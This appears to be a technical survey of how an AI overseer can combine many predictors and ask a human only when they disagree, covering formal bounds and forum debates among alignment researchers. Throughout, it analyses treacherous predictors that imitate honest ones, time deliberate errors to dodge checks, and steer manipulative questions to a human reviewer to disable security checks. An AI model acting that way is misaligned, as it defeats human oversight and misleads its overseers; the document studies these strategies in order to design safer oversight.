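A bound of N − 1 is useful for 100 predictors but almost useless for a class that contains every rule of some kind. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a simple example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), a class in which each rule answers "yes" to exactly one input and "no" to all the others. With 20 yes/no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and as many rules. Every new input divides the survivors, because one answers "yes" and the rest answer "no". In the worst case, each label deletes only one rule, so the learner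 asks 1,048,575 times. A learner allowed to guess could answer "no" until its first mistake, which would reveal the true rule.

More natural rules have the same problem. Suppose the engineer approves a change only if it passes every check on her private list, drawn from n possible checks. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 possible checks, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may need about a million labels.

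They found no measure like the VC dimension for predicting how many labels a class needs. They also left open how to adapt KWIK to cases where the true rule is outside the class.

### Allowing one mistake

In these examples, the learner asks for many labels because it isn't allowed to guess. Sayedi and colleagues let it make up to k mistakes. Their method works as follows when there are 100 predictors, one of them perfect, and k = 1.

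1. If fewer than ten survivors are in the minority, answer with the majority.
2. If the minority has ten or more members, ask. Both sides now have at least ten members, so the label deletes at least ten predictors. This can't happen more than ten times.
3. If a majority answer turns out to be wrong, only the minority survives, which is fewer than ten predictors. Use the unanimity rule from then on, at a cost of fewer than ten further labels.

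The total is below 20 labels, compared with 99 for an overseer who is not allowed any mistakes. For N predictors, the threshold is √N and the bound is 2√N labels. Adjusting the threshold as the version space shrinks reduces the bound to about √(2N), or 14 labels for 100 predictors.

The calculation is the same as in a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with a single egg has to try every floor from the bottom up. With two eggs, they can go up in large steps until the first one breaks, then use the second to test the floors they skipped. Breaking the first egg corresponds to the permitted mistake. With k mistakes, the bound is

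$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}.$$

| Mistakes allowed | Label bound, 100 predictors | Label bound, a million predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 300 |
| 3 | 13 | 126 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |

The first row uses the exact value, N − 1. In the last row, 100 predictors need no queries because the halving algorithm makes at most six mistakes. Most of the saving comes from allowing the first mistake.

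But the overseer has to notice its mistake. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner sees the right answer after every question, including those it answered itself. An overseer who sees labels only when it asks would never reach step 3. Suppose one predictor is honest and the other 99 approve a series of dangerous changes. The minority has fewer than ten members, so the overseer follows the majority. It asks for no label, deletes no predictors, and does the same on every later question. The method is then worse than Castro and colleagues', which would sometimes ask at random.

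Some mistakes are obvious, such as a software change that crashes the product, but others, such as a hidden security hole, may go unnoticed for years. Even when the overseer does notice, an opponent can choose the question on which the permitted mistake occurs, so an overseer who can't tolerate the worst possible mistake has to keep k at zero.

For some classes, the permitted mistakes can all be harmless. Suppose the engineer has a private list of some of the 100 files and rejects any change that touches a file on it. Sayedi and colleagues' method for rules of this form tracks which files are certainly on the list and which are certainly off it.

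- If a change touches a listed file, reject it. If it touches only files that are off the list, approve it.
- If it touches exactly one file of unknown status and no listed file, ask. The label settles that file.
- If it touches two or more files of unknown status, reject it without asking. If this turns out to be wrong, all those files are off the list.

The overseer makes at most 50 mistakes, and if it makes M of them, it asks at most 100 − 2M times. It does this without going through all 2^100 possible lists. Its only mistakes are rejections of good changes, so it never approves a bad one. If nobody notices these mistakes, it may keep rejecting good changes.

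### Imitating a human who answers at random

The unanimity rule also has a probabilistic version, which allows for a human whose answers vary. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a program that acts in place of a human and can hand any decision back. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the program could restart after each episode, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. This paper allows no restarts, and the behavior of both the human and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far.

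The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the human, each with a prior weight. Each model assigns a probability to every possible action. At each step, the imitator does the following.

1. Compute each model's posterior weight. This is its prior weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the human's actual choices, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't count as evidence.
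2. Rank the models by posterior weight. Consult a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any consulted model gives it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the human to choose.

Suppose that three models of the engineer remain.

| Model | Posterior weight | Weight divided by the running total | Probability of "approve" | Probability of "reject" |
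|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With α = 0.2, the imitator consults only the first two. It approves with probability 0.8, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks the engineer with probability 0.1. A smaller α makes it more cautious, so it asks more often. With α = 0.05, it consults all three, and the probability of approving falls to 0.3, the probability of rejecting stays at 0.1 and the probability of asking rises to 0.6.

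If every model is deterministic, the minimum probability for an action is 1 when all the consulted models choose it and 0 otherwise. With 100 such models of equal prior weight and α at most 1/100, the method is exactly the unanimity rule.

The minimum protects against bad models the same way unanimity does. As long as the true model is among those consulted, the imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the human would, so it can't choose an action the human would never take, even if every other model gives that action a high probability.

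Two theorems describe how often the true model is among those consulted and how often the imitator asks. Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions, and θ_t the probability of asking at step t. Both theorems assume that the true model is on the list. Theorem 1 limits the queries:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

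Theorem 2 concerns safety:

$$\Pr\left[\text{the imitator consults the true model at every step}\right] \ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The second has a short proof. A model with a posterior weight of at least α always qualifies, because the running total never exceeds 1. The true model can therefore drop out only if the reciprocal of its weight rises from 1/w to more than 1/α. When the human's choices follow the true model, the expected value of this reciprocal after the next label equals its current value. A classical inequality then implies that the reciprocal grows by a factor of w/α or more with probability at most α/w.

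The query theorem is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, so it allows infinitely many queries as long as they become rare. With 100 equally weighted models and two actions, 95% safety requires α = 0.0005, which makes the bound about 39 trillion. In a shorter stream, the theorem would permit a query on every question. If the true model has one tenth the prior weight, α must also be divided by ten to keep the same level of safety, and the two changes together raise the bound by a factor of about 10,000. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

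Their toy experiment needed far fewer queries than the bound in Theorem 1, which for this case is a 51-digit number. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom wants a different random mixture of four features, such as vegetarian food or a Michelin star. A client leaves once there is strong enough evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right mixture. The imitator had 531,441 models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, which puts the chance of ever dropping the true model at about one in 190 million. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

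Another theorem shows that a chain of events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge stays unlikely with the imitator, provided that the true model is always consulted and the environment doesn't react to who chose an action. This bound is also too loose for practical use. With the 100 models above and 10,000 questions, it drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the human is less than about e^(−16,000,000).

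The overseer has to choose α well below w without knowing which model is true. The method also needs a list that contains an exact model of the human, including her inconsistencies. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings.

### Making each mistake cheap

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's work on avoiding catastrophe allows infinite classes of rules and some wrong answers, as long as these do little harm. They call the human a "mentor", who may be imperfect but should almost always be safe, and they measure how much riskier the system is than the mentor.

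They first prove that a simple class of rules is not enough. Suppose the engineer rejects only changes whose risk score falls in one narrow band, any wrong answer is fatal, and the overseer can request 100 labels for 10,000 random questions. Divide the scores into 1,000 equal sections and hide the band in one of them at random. The labels cover at most 100 sections, so they miss the band at least 90% of the time. About ten questions will still fall in the band, and the overseer can't tell which. As the stream gets longer, the chance of catastrophe goes to 1 for any method that asks about a shrinking fraction of the questions. This holds even though the class of bands has a VC dimension of only 2 and nobody is choosing the questions maliciously.

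The assumption that Plaut and colleagues add is "local generalization". Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the answer to question x is a, and let π(x) be the mentor's answer. Then for any two questions x and x′,

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Reusing the mentor's answer to a similar question therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two questions. This isn't enough if her rule can be arbitrarily complicated, because an opponent can change the right answer from one small section to the next. Plaut and colleagues also require her rule to come from a known class that would be learnable if no mistakes were catastrophic. Either the class has finite VC dimension and the questions follow the "smoothed" setting, or it has finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent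 can force on the best deterministic learner in the realizable case. It is infinite for cut-offs on a continuous scale.

Under these conditions, Hedge proposes an answer, and the system measures the distance from the current question to the nearest earlier one to which the mentor gave that same answer. If the distance is above a threshold, the system asks the mentor. Otherwise it gives the proposed answer. It also occasionally asks at random to keep Hedge's weights up to date.

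Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Up to constants and logarithms, a stream of a million questions, each described by a single number, leads to about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The total extra risk is therefore about 1%, and it shrinks as the stream gets longer. For T questions, each described by n numbers, the extra risk falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

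*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to settings where each action affects what happens next, as when one software change determines which changes people propose later. The usual definition of regret can be too lenient here, because it often compares the system with a better policy only in the situations the system has reached. A system that has done so much damage that no action can help can then score perfectly from that point on. The 2025 paper instead compares two separate histories, one with the system in charge and one with the mentor in charge.

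The proof shows that any algorithm with a small enough total risk in the catastrophe problem also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor over the whole history. Both the lost reward and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T. Plaut and colleagues say this may be the first proof that a system can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment without resets.

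The rates get much worse as the number of values needed to describe each question grows. The table includes only the powers of T, calculated for a million questions, so it can be used to compare the rates but not to predict actual results.

| Numbers per question (n) | Extra risk, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
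| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

At n = 10, halving the 2024 risk term requires a stream about two million times as long. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions, and with that many, these bounds guarantee almost nothing on a stream of realistic length.

The distance check is the other weak point. A one-character edit can turn a safe software change into a dangerous one, so a suitable representation has to place the two versions far apart. The system needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant question, though it doesn't need to know the full representation or L. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

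### When there is nobody to ask

Sometimes no human is available in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the query with a safe default, such as leaving the software unchanged. The system either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or acts and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It observes a noisy version of the reward only when it acts. Its existing policy works well on one familiar input, and the reward for acting changes gradually with distance from that input.

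Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every option once, which can be very harmful here. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance from the familiar input to be infinite, some reward function gives infinite expected regret to any algorithm that always acts on its first input. Their method acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting wherever results so far show that acting does harm. For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, although the bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

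Caution also has a limit, because the method learns only from small, survivable losses near the familiar input. If every input in a stream of length T lies at distance T from the familiar one, a single trial could lose more than acting correctly on the whole stream could gain, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. An overseer with even one reliable human could learn from that person's answers without running the trial.

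## How many labels a treacherous predictor can force

With 100 predictors, one of them perfect, the unanimity rule requires at most 99 labels from the overseer. The actual number depends on how the other predictors err.

Suppose first that the 99 bad predictors guess, each answering every question with its own coin toss. About half of them are wrong on any question, and the label deletes those. The average number left falls from 99 to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.8. The overseer pays for a label on question j only if at least one bad predictor makes its first mistake there, so the expected number of labels is

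$$\sum_{j\ge 1}\left[1-\left(1-2^{-j}\right)^{99}\right]\approx 7.0.$$

Now suppose that the 99 bad predictors know all the right answers, but each errs on a different dangerous software change and answers every other question correctly. Each error breaks the unanimity and each label deletes only one predictor, so the overseer needs 99 labels. The errors form an identity matrix, with one row per bad predictor and one column per dangerous change, and this case shows that the limit of N − 1 labels can be reached. If the bad predictors erred in groups of nine, 11 labels would be enough.

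The overseer gives no wrong answer in either case, but getting rid of the guessers costs only about $3,500 at the oncologist's rate.

Most of the difference comes from how rarely the predictors err. If each bad predictor is careless rather than treacherous and errs at random on 1% of the questions, a similar calculation gives about 79 labels. Treachery raises this only to 99, but it also lets each predictor make its one error on the question where an error does the most damage.

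Searching a pool for better questions doesn't remove the problem. Hanneke and Yang prove that in the realizable case, every active learner needs, in the worst case, a number of labels at least on the order of the star number or of one divided by the permitted error rate, whichever is smaller. The star number of these 100 predictors is 99. An overseer that tolerates errors on a tenth of the questions may need only about ten labels, because most of the rare errors fall within that tolerance. The smaller number of labels doesn't help much if a single error can destroy the backups.

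### One label for 100,000 questions

Labels are much scarcer in the earlier example, where a system gets 100,000 questions and one human answer a day, and a single unacceptable prediction makes the day bad. The example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* gives the assumptions behind its figures.

Christiano measures predictions by their log loss. If a predictor assigns probability p to the answer the human then gives, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024.

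- Some predictor is good enough. Any other predictor whose expected loss over a day's questions is within 1 bit of its loss also has a good day.
- The system's own predictor loses at most 10 bits more than the good one in total, over any sequence of labels, however long.

A mixture of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is the good predictor, satisfies the second assumption because it gives every sequence of answers at least 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, of the probability that the good predictor gives it.

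On a bad day, the system's predictor has at least 1 bit of excess loss spread over 100,000 questions, so a label on a random question exposes at least a hundred-thousandth of a bit on average. Since there are only 10 bits to expose, random checks can allow up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, though he doesn't prove that none can. His worst case has about 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, each of which disagrees with all the others on one question of its own. If one of them is true, all the others are wrong on its question. The system follows the others and has a bad day every day until the human happens to label that question. With one label a day and nothing to distinguish the 1,000 odd answers, this can take 1,000 days. In general, the suspected minimum number of bad days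 is the smaller of 2^R and N, where R is the number of bits (10 here, since 2^10 is about 1,000) and N is the number of questions.

Suppose an overseer has an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, with at least a thousandth of the weight on good ones. The overseer can reach this floor by asking each day about the question that splits the weight most evenly. The proof is short if every hypothesis gives a definite answer.

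1. On a bad day, the system's answer to some question differs from the good hypotheses' answer, so each side of that question has at least a thousandth of the original weight.
2. The most evenly split question therefore also has at least that much weight on each side.
3. Whichever side the human contradicts, the label deletes at least a thousandth of the original weight. This can't happen more than 1,000 times.

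If the weight always splits evenly, ten labels are enough instead of 1,000, just as seven were enough for the guessers.

A neural network doesn't come with such a list. Christiano considers using the predictor to find questions that it will answer badly, but a large loss on a question doesn't show that a label there is useful. If the engineer decides a borderline change by a coin toss, the system's predictor and the good predictor both lose 1 bit on it, and the label teaches the system nothing. A label is useful when the gap between the two losses is large, and Christiano sees no way to estimate that gap without access to the hypotheses. He acknowledges that the problem may be impossible.

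He wants a bound that doesn't grow with the number of questions because he is considering far larger sets of questions. In one version, a user asks how many 100-bit prime numbers there are. The human splits the question into primes whose second bit is 0 and primes whose second bit is 1, and the system predicts the answers to both parts, which split again in the same way. The whole tree has about 10³⁰ possible questions. An error deep in the tree can make the first answer wrong, and random checks would almost never find it.

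### Each predictor alone once

The pattern of each predictor giving one odd answer came up again when Michael Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2021), presented a theorem on imitation to the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen is the first author of the paper with Hutter and Nanda, whose imitator acts only to the extent that its most plausible models of the human agree. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model with goals of its own, which behaves well until it has a reason not to.

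In the first comment below the post, Christiano described a case in which the overseer must ask about almost everything even though the human is completely predictable. The following version has four predictors, of which C is honest.

| Decision | A | B | C | D | Engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | approve | reject | approve | approve | approve |
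| 3 | approve | approve | reject | approve | reject |
| 4 | approve | approve | approve | reject | approve |

On each decision, one predictor predicts that approval would be catastrophic and the other three approve. The warning is false on decisions 1, 2 and 4, but on decision 3 it comes from the honest predictor and is true. The overseer sees the same three-to-one split every time and doesn't know which predictor is honest. A majority vote would approve every time, with catastrophic results on decision 3.

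In the earlier example, where the 99 took turns, following the majority would have been safe and required no labels. Here the overseer has to ask. Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't all alike, because some predictors have been removed before the later decisions. Decision 3, for instance, removes every remaining bad predictor at once. With 100 predictors, the overseer asks about 50 times if the honest predictor's turn comes at a random point, and 99 times in the worst case. Cohen agreed that the number of labels still grows in proportion to N, or 1/p(truth), where p(truth) is the honest predictor's share of the starting weight.

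The goal in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* was for the number of queries to grow not much faster than linearly with the number of predictors. The unanimity rule achieves that, and Christiano's case rules out slower growth unless the overseer makes a further assumption.

Linear growth is fine for 100 predictors that an overseer has bought or trained, but impractical if the predictors are all the programs that might describe a human. Christiano guessed that the correct program has a prior weight, p(truth), below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, so 1/p(truth) would have more than 30 trillion digits. Learning theorists usually look for bounds that grow with the logarithm of 1/p(truth), which would be more than 10¹⁴ here (in base 2).

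Cohen thought the case unrealistic, at least at the start of training. If the first thing to predict were a paragraph of ordinary text, he argued, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would get it wrong. While that continues, each label rules out at least half of those that remain, and about 20 labels are enough for a true model with a prior weight of one in a million. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting the imitator with a run of consecutive queries and using the weights at the end of the run as the prior for the theorems. The gain depends on how the models err. Ten labels raise the honest predictor's weight from 1% to about 95% on average if the other 99 predictors guess, but only to 1.1% if they err one at a time.

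In Christiano's view, labels quickly remove the models that can't predict the human, but this fast phase must end if any models are treacherous. The remaining models can all predict the human, and any errors they make are deliberate, so the number of further labels depends on the ratio of treacherous to honest models.

### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with an algorithm that handles the two phases separately. It assumes yes/no answers, a predictable human and predictors that give definite answers. The overseer must also know two numbers in advance:

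- δ, a lower limit on the honest predictor's prior weight. The overseer drops every predictor below it at the start.
- ε, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the treacherous predictors, which Kosoy calls malign.

For each question, the overseer adds up the prior weight of the surviving predictors on each side. If one side is empty, or the two totals differ by more than ε, it gives the heavier side's answer. Otherwise it asks the human and deletes the predictors that were wrong.

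When the overseer answers without asking, treacherous predictors can't decide the answer. Cohen replied that they can shift the balance by at most ε, so the heavier side would still have won without them. Kosoy assumes that a vote among the remaining predictors is safe.

The bound on labels comes from following M, the total weight of the survivors.

1. The overseer asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so each side has at most (M + ε)/2. After the label, the survivors' weight is no more than that.
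2. The part of M above ε therefore at least halves with every label. It starts below 1, so after log₂(1/ε) labels it is below ε, and M is below 2ε.
3. Each survivor has a weight of at least δ, so there can now be at most 2ε/δ of them. Every later label deletes at least one.

The total is at most log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ, or

$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

If ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 10 and ε/δ is 100, which suggests about 110 labels. An exact limit is 116, because after 17 labels the survivors' weight is below 0.00101, so at most 100 predictors remain, and 99 more labels would reduce them to one. Under the unanimity rule, the same list could contain 100,000 predictors of weight δ and require 99,999 labels. At the oncologist's rate, the maximum cost falls from about $50 million to $58,000.

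Christiano's hard case is consistent with this. In that case, 99 of 100 equally weighted predictors are treacherous, so ε is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε/δ is 99. Kosoy's rule saves labels when most of the wrong predictors are honestly mistaken rather than treacherous.

The drawback is that the overseer gives some wrong answers. If honest but mistaken predictors with 60% of the weight approve a change and the rest reject it, the overseer approves without asking. Because it sees no label, it removes no predictors and will make the same mistake next time, and the bound doesn't limit how often this happens. Kosoy assumes that such mistakes are safe. In an earlier comment, she conceded that this kind of assumption is "cheating", since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

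Christiano accepted that the rule settles how many queries are needed for predictable humans and predictors with explicit weights. For humans whose answers vary, he expected the second term to become ε²/δ², because a treacherous predictor could then avoid detection by shifting probabilities only slightly. That would raise the 100 in the example to 10,000. Cohen was less sure that the extension is routine, because error probabilities can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity.

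Running enough hypotheses to be sure of including the honest one could also multiply the computing power needed for every prediction by ε/δ. Christiano thinks training a neural network is more like searching for the single most probable hypothesis than like keeping a weighted list. Kosoy suggested substitutes for the list, such as training many networks from different starting points, or training a second model to give the opposite answer to each question and comparing how easily the two models fit. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's 2007 method uses a test similar to the second. Neither substitute has a proof that the honest hypothesis would be among the models found.

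### If honesty takes a hundred more bits

The saving depends on ε/δ, and the participants disagreed about whether that ratio is small. Under the kind of prior they had in mind, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. Christiano said it wouldn't surprise him if the honest model needed 100 more bits than an effective treacherous one. In a model of a trillion bits, that is only one part in ten billion, but it makes ε/δ at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one label per second, 10³⁰ labels would take roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. An overseer who can provide a million labels can handle a difference of only about 20 bits.

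A large ratio of treacherous to honest weight can force many labels only if it comes from many separate models. Cohen objected that a treacherous model with 10³⁰ times the honest model's weight is still a single model, so one label deletes it the first time it errs and the honest model disagrees. Christiano answered, and Cohen conceded, that a large ratio would come from many models. If a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with 100 arbitrary bits gives 2¹⁰⁰ different programs no longer than the honest one. If the added bits instead affect what the program does, they could make each version err at a different time.

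He was optimistic mainly because he thought an honest model was probably shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to give a wrong one. He argued that removing the second part leaves a shorter, honest model, so his best guess for the number of extra bits honesty needs was negative.

Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The honest model might be the long program that a short, treacherous model generates. The treacherous model could derive it through reasoning that is easy to specify, while a direct description of the honest model would have to spell everything out. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, the inner alignment problem would need no further solution, because the overseer could use the shortest model that fits.

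Cohen said that he expected this, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, nobody knows how to show that a model with its own goals must be more complex than one without them. His estimate is therefore an intuition, and Christiano's 100 bits is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

Kosoy at first argued that the ratio should be moderate, then withdrew the argument. The treacherous hypothesis that worried her describes a simulated world whose inhabitants predict the human correctly to gain influence later. An honest hypothesis has to specify where in the universe the overseer's data come from, which takes many bits. The inhabitants of the simulated world would choose data from a place where a wrong answer is valuable to them, so their hypothesis needs almost no extra bits to specify the location.

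Kosoy proposed using a prior under which specifying the location adds little complexity to any hypothesis, removing the simulators' advantage. Christiano feared that an attacker would exploit any remaining difference between such a prior and the right one. Kosoy thought that most flaws in a prior would raise or lower the weights of honest and treacherous hypotheses together, leaving their ratio much the same.

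### Whether the errors would be spread out

Many treacherous predictors can force many labels only if they err at different times. If a billion of them err on the same question, one label removes them all. In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Cohen argued that treacherous predictors would often err together. Some questions matter much more than others, and treacherous predictors would err where the effect is large, so many of them would err on the same few questions.

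If the predictors spread out their errors, they would reduce the overseer's label budget, but he compared this to a public good. The predictor that errs first, on some minor question, uses up one label and is removed. Only those that wait can benefit, so no predictor has a reason to go first.

Christiano thought competent predictors would avoid the crowded moments. If an error on the most important question has a 99.99% chance of leading to a query, a predictor does better to err on a less important question where the overseer probably won't ask. He gave a rough argument for how much harm this allows. Suppose the overseer can request a billion labels and faces two billion treacherous predictors. For at least one of the two billion best opportunities for harm, the overseer's chance of asking must be at most one half. A predictor that errs there can expect to do at least half the harm possible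 at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

Cohen answered that the overseer doesn't have to guess where the errors will come, because the predictors commit to their answers first and any error triggers a query as long as the honest predictor is still in the comparison. This is correct under the unanimity rule, and 99 labels are enough for 100 predictors. Christiano's argument applies when the treacherous predictors outnumber the labels, because the overseer must then either leave some disputes unchecked or stop answering disputed questions once the labels run out. Cohen preferred to count the long-run percentage of questions that need a label, and by that measure a predictor that delays its error for a very long time does little harm.

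Evan Hubinger, another commenter, asked why the predictors wouldn't coordinate. Cohen saw no mechanism for it, since they are separate hypotheses that don't affect one another. Cohen also argued that a predictor that lets others make the sacrifices gains as much as those that make them. Ofer, also a commenter, replied that coordination might not be needed, because a treacherous predictor could prefer a takeover by another treacherous predictor to a 0.1% chance of its own success and a 99.9% chance that the humans end the experiment. Cohen granted that some might think this way, but expected most to want such different things that another's victory would be worth almost nothing to them.

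Hubinger also described a plan in which all the treacherous models imitate the honest one perfectly until they hold so much of the weight that the imitator no longer consults it, and then they all err together. Perfect imitation can't produce this shift, because each label multiplies the weights of models that give the same predictions by the same factor. The danger is that α, the threshold for consulting a model, is too high from the start. With 99 treacherous models and one honest one of equal weight, an imitator with α = 0.02 may leave out the honest model from the first question, while one with α = 0.005 includes it and will continue to do so however long the others imitate it.

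### Two later results

Work since 2021 has extended these guarantees to other settings, but they still depend on the honest hypothesis's prior weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the chance that an action causes harm, using a weighted list of theories about the world. One of its bounds uses only the leading theories and requires the same condition on α as Cohen and colleagues' imitator. For 95% safety, α must be below 0.05 times the true theory's prior weight.

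A second bound uses every theory on the list. With probability at least 95%, the true chance of harm is never more than

$$\max_i \frac{(\text{current weight of theory } i)\times(\text{chance of harm according to } i)}{0.05\times(\text{prior weight of the true theory})}.$$

Suppose a theory with a current weight of 0.001 predicts that harm is certain, and the true theory has a prior weight of 0.00001. The bound is then 0.001/0.0000005 = 2,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, evidence would have to reduce the weight of the theory predicting harm to five in a billion. A treacherous theory that raises false alarms could therefore keep an overseer from approving harmless actions for a long time.

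Plaut and colleagues avoid the prior weight by assuming something about the questions instead. In their 2025 paper, they add their distance check to an ordinary method for active learning on adversarial sequences.

This would catch the lone warning in Christiano's case. If the dangerous change resembles nothing the engineer has approved, the system asks her before approving it. If it closely resembles a change she did approve, their assumption of local generalization implies that approving it adds little risk. The timing of a predictor's error no longer matters, because the check compares only the questions, regardless of who proposed the answer. However, the number of queries grows steeply as each question takes more numbers to describe.

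## Who chooses the question that reaches the human

Any rule that sends disputed questions to a human gives the predictors some control over what the human reads. In this report so far, that control has only affected how many labels the overseer buys. But the wording of a question can also mislead or manipulate the person who reads it.

### Searching for the most disputed question

In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, alignment researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out a danger in Christiano's strategy of asking the human the most disputed question. A bad predictor can deliberately disagree with the good one on a "weird" question, and the search then selects that question for the human to answer.

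Suppose two predictors remain, one honest and one treacherous, with equal weight. Every dispute between them is an even split, so the treacherous predictor controls the search by choosing where to differ. It could pick a software change whose description is written to persuade the engineer to switch off a security check. Her label eliminates the predictor, but only after she has read the description.

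The danger grows as the search covers more possible questions. In a backlog of 10,000 real changes, the worst the predictor can do is pick the most harmful one. If the search covers every possible text of a thousand characters, the predictor can in effect write the question.

Searching among invented questions can fail even when nobody is malicious. In 1992 Lang and Baum reported trying to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits with an algorithm that made up its own questions. The algorithm tended to produce blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, which people couldn't label reliably, so the attempt failed.

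### Taking questions only as they arrive

Taylor's remedy is to give up the search. The overseer answers each question before seeing the next.

1. When a question arrives, look at the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they disagree significantly, ask the human, give the human's answer and score every predictor against it.
3. Otherwise, give their consensus answer.

The unanimity rule is a strict version of this, in which one error disqualifies a predictor and any disagreement counts as significant. Taylor didn't specify either threshold or prove a bound on the number of queries.

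Under Taylor's scheme, a single predictor can't make the overseer ask an arbitrary question and has to wait for a suitable one to arrive. She argues that asking a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to do harm if the rest of the system is set up correctly. That condition may fail when outsiders can add to the stream of questions. If anyone can submit a software change, an attacker can write the manipulative message, and a treacherous predictor can bring it to the engineer's attention by disputing it.

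Random checks remove the predictors' influence over which question reaches the human. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system consults a human on each decision with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. For a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, that is one consultation a day on average. According to Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, if the system can't predict which decisions the human will check, its behaviour on those decisions must be representative of the rest. But random checks need many labels to find a rare error, which is why they allowed a million bad days in Christiano's example.

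### When the question comes at a bad time

With random checks, the system acts on its own prediction and the human can respond hours later. In Taylor's scheme, the system has to wait for the human whenever the predictors disagree, and she acknowledges that this could happen at a bad time.

Under the unanimity rule, each bad predictor can force one pause before a label eliminates it, and a treacherous one can choose when. If 99 treacherous predictors save their errors for an outage that needs a long series of repairs, and each label takes an hour, they can delay the repairs by 99 hours.

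Taylor's partial remedy is to predict which questions are likely to come up, find one that the predictors dispute, and ask the human about it in advance. ActiveHedge similarly takes questions from later in its backlog. The unanimity rule still uses at most N − 1 labels, including those for questions asked in advance.

Taylor wants this search to be weak, so it shouldn't look at the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities. The question it finds will then have low mutual information with those internals, so a predictor can put very little of its own design into the question. If the overseer generates K candidate questions independently of the predictors, their disagreements can only determine which candidate it picks. That choice carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates.

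A predictor can still pick the most harmful candidate on the list. If one likely question in a million is harmful, a list of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful one, while a list of ten million almost certainly contains one.

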